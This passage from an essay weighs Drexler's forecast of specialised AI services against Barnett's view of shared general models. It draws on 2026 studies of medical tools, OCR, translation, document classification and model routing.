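Drexler published a reassessment less than a month after Barnett's criticism. He accepted that language models undercut some of his arguments, but pointed out that general abilities can support focused roles. Developers can turn a general model into a translator or a medical adviser through further training or instructions, which often makes it cheaper and more reliable at that task. He had earlier described how self-driving cars could pool what they learned, and foundation models extend this pooling to many tasks. He also expected the leading general products to use several models, even for language tasks.

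This is a reasonable answer to Barnett, who thought Drexler's model needed an update, not that its core was wrong. But it makes Drexler's model harder to test, because if a service can be any role that a general model plays, a world with three AI models could fit his description as well as one with three million.

A reader of Barnett's criticism objected that AI had become far more unified than anyone would have guessed from the 2019 report. Every copy of GPT-4 had the same training and knowledge and much the same values, and an upgrade reached all of them. A few large companies had each built one large model, when there could have been an economy of components from many suppliers. Barnett replied that each copy did a bounded job for its user, as Drexler had described, and that the copies did not work together towards a common goal. He added that human assistants are also general, and people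 still divide up their work.

Barnett was right that the copies had no common plan, but they did have a common origin, as the reader said. That common origin makes automation cheap, but it also means that a flaw in the original model can appear in every service built on it. A common plan would matter more to Drexler's claim that machines could do all human work without a general agent.

The same reader said that Drexler's forecast would look better if there were millions of adapted versions of the largest models, owned by different companies. Many models do exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The most downloaded one at the time was a specialised model for detecting explicit images.

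But the total is much larger than the number of different services. One IBM model had 146 descendants on the site. Of the 18 that developers had made directly from it, five had been trained further, and the other 13 were copies stored with less numerical precision to run on cheaper computers. Companies also keep many of the most capable models to themselves, so outsiders can adapt those only as far as the owners allow.

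### General models in many roles

Many products in 2026 combine Drexler's division into roles with Barnett's shared training. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a medical product whose seven functions include questioning the patient, translating, reading attachments, finding references and making the final recommendation. Four general models from OpenAI perform these functions, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, serves as the assistant, the translator and the follow-up agent. A simple routing program passes the work between them.

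Translation was Drexler's main example of a service, and general models now do it very well. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automated judge ranked strong general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. No human scores were available to check the judge's ratings, and it may favour polished prose over accuracy. The small models were also mostly general ones, so the ranking is better evidence about size than about specialisation.

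General models have different strengths, so using more than one can help. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), no model led at everything in August 2026. On one set of tests, a system that chose between just two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched one that always picked the best of all the models compared. This divides the labour far more coarsely than a separate service for each task would.

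### Where specialised models still do better

Small specialised models have done best at narrow tasks with clear answers. GLM-OCR, which converts images of documents into text, tables and formulas, has 0.9 billion parameters. It scored 94.6 on a standard test, compared with 90.3 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 89.2 for a general model with 235 billion parameters, according to the *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026). By September, the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) listed three models of about this size with scores between 96.6 and 96.9 on a newer version of the test.

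These developers tested their own products, and the results depend on which documents are used. GLM-OCR scored only 85.1 on a harder test in Xiaomi's report. The *Logics-Parsing-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes another test, in which Gemini 3 Pro beat both the report's own model and several specialised document readers.

Sorting documents into fixed categories is another task where extra training helps. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) found that the best-known general models were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate than a smaller model trained for the task, though the gap shrank to 7.4 points on real data. Some of the general models' errors were failures to follow the format, such as GPT-5 making up category names. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters, trained for the task,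 rivalled leading general models at extracting relationships from text, such as who is married to whom. These small models could run on an ordinary desktop computer with a good graphics card.

The document sorter was adapted from Qwen 3.5, a general model from Alibaba. The sorter's success supports Barnett's account as much as Drexler's, because its developers paid to adapt the model but got the original training almost free.

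In medicine, a good general model often beats a specialised one. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on *LiveMedBench* (2026), well ahead of the best specialised medical model. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two general models by about 17% and 20%, but another model with no medical training, Qwen3-8B, had the best average. *Medmarks* (2026) also found that medical training helped, but a newer general model narrowly beat one medical model on questions with checkable answers. The medical model was still ahead on open-ended questions. Developers of specialised models may therefore have to pay for adaptation again whenever a better general model comes out.

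A specialised product beat general models in a large comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, usefulness and three other measures. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 38% of its comparisons with Opus 4.8, and many of the rest were ties. Its overall margin on accuracy (wins minus losses) was about 25 percentage points.

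OpenEvidence supplied the questions, which came from its own users, and sent out the surveys. Its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from an independent source, and stronger general models have come out since. Its largest advantage was in the quality of sources, so the product's handling of medical literature may have contributed as much as the model inside it. Feng and colleagues conclude that careful customisation can make a tool considerably better for its users, not that general models are unsuitable for the job.

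Hospitals can use general and specialised models together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialised medical models on three kinds of clinical decision, and the combination did better than either alone. The specialised models were most useful for analysing particular kinds of medical data. The system also called in a doctor when it was too uncertain, so it was designed to automate only part of the work.
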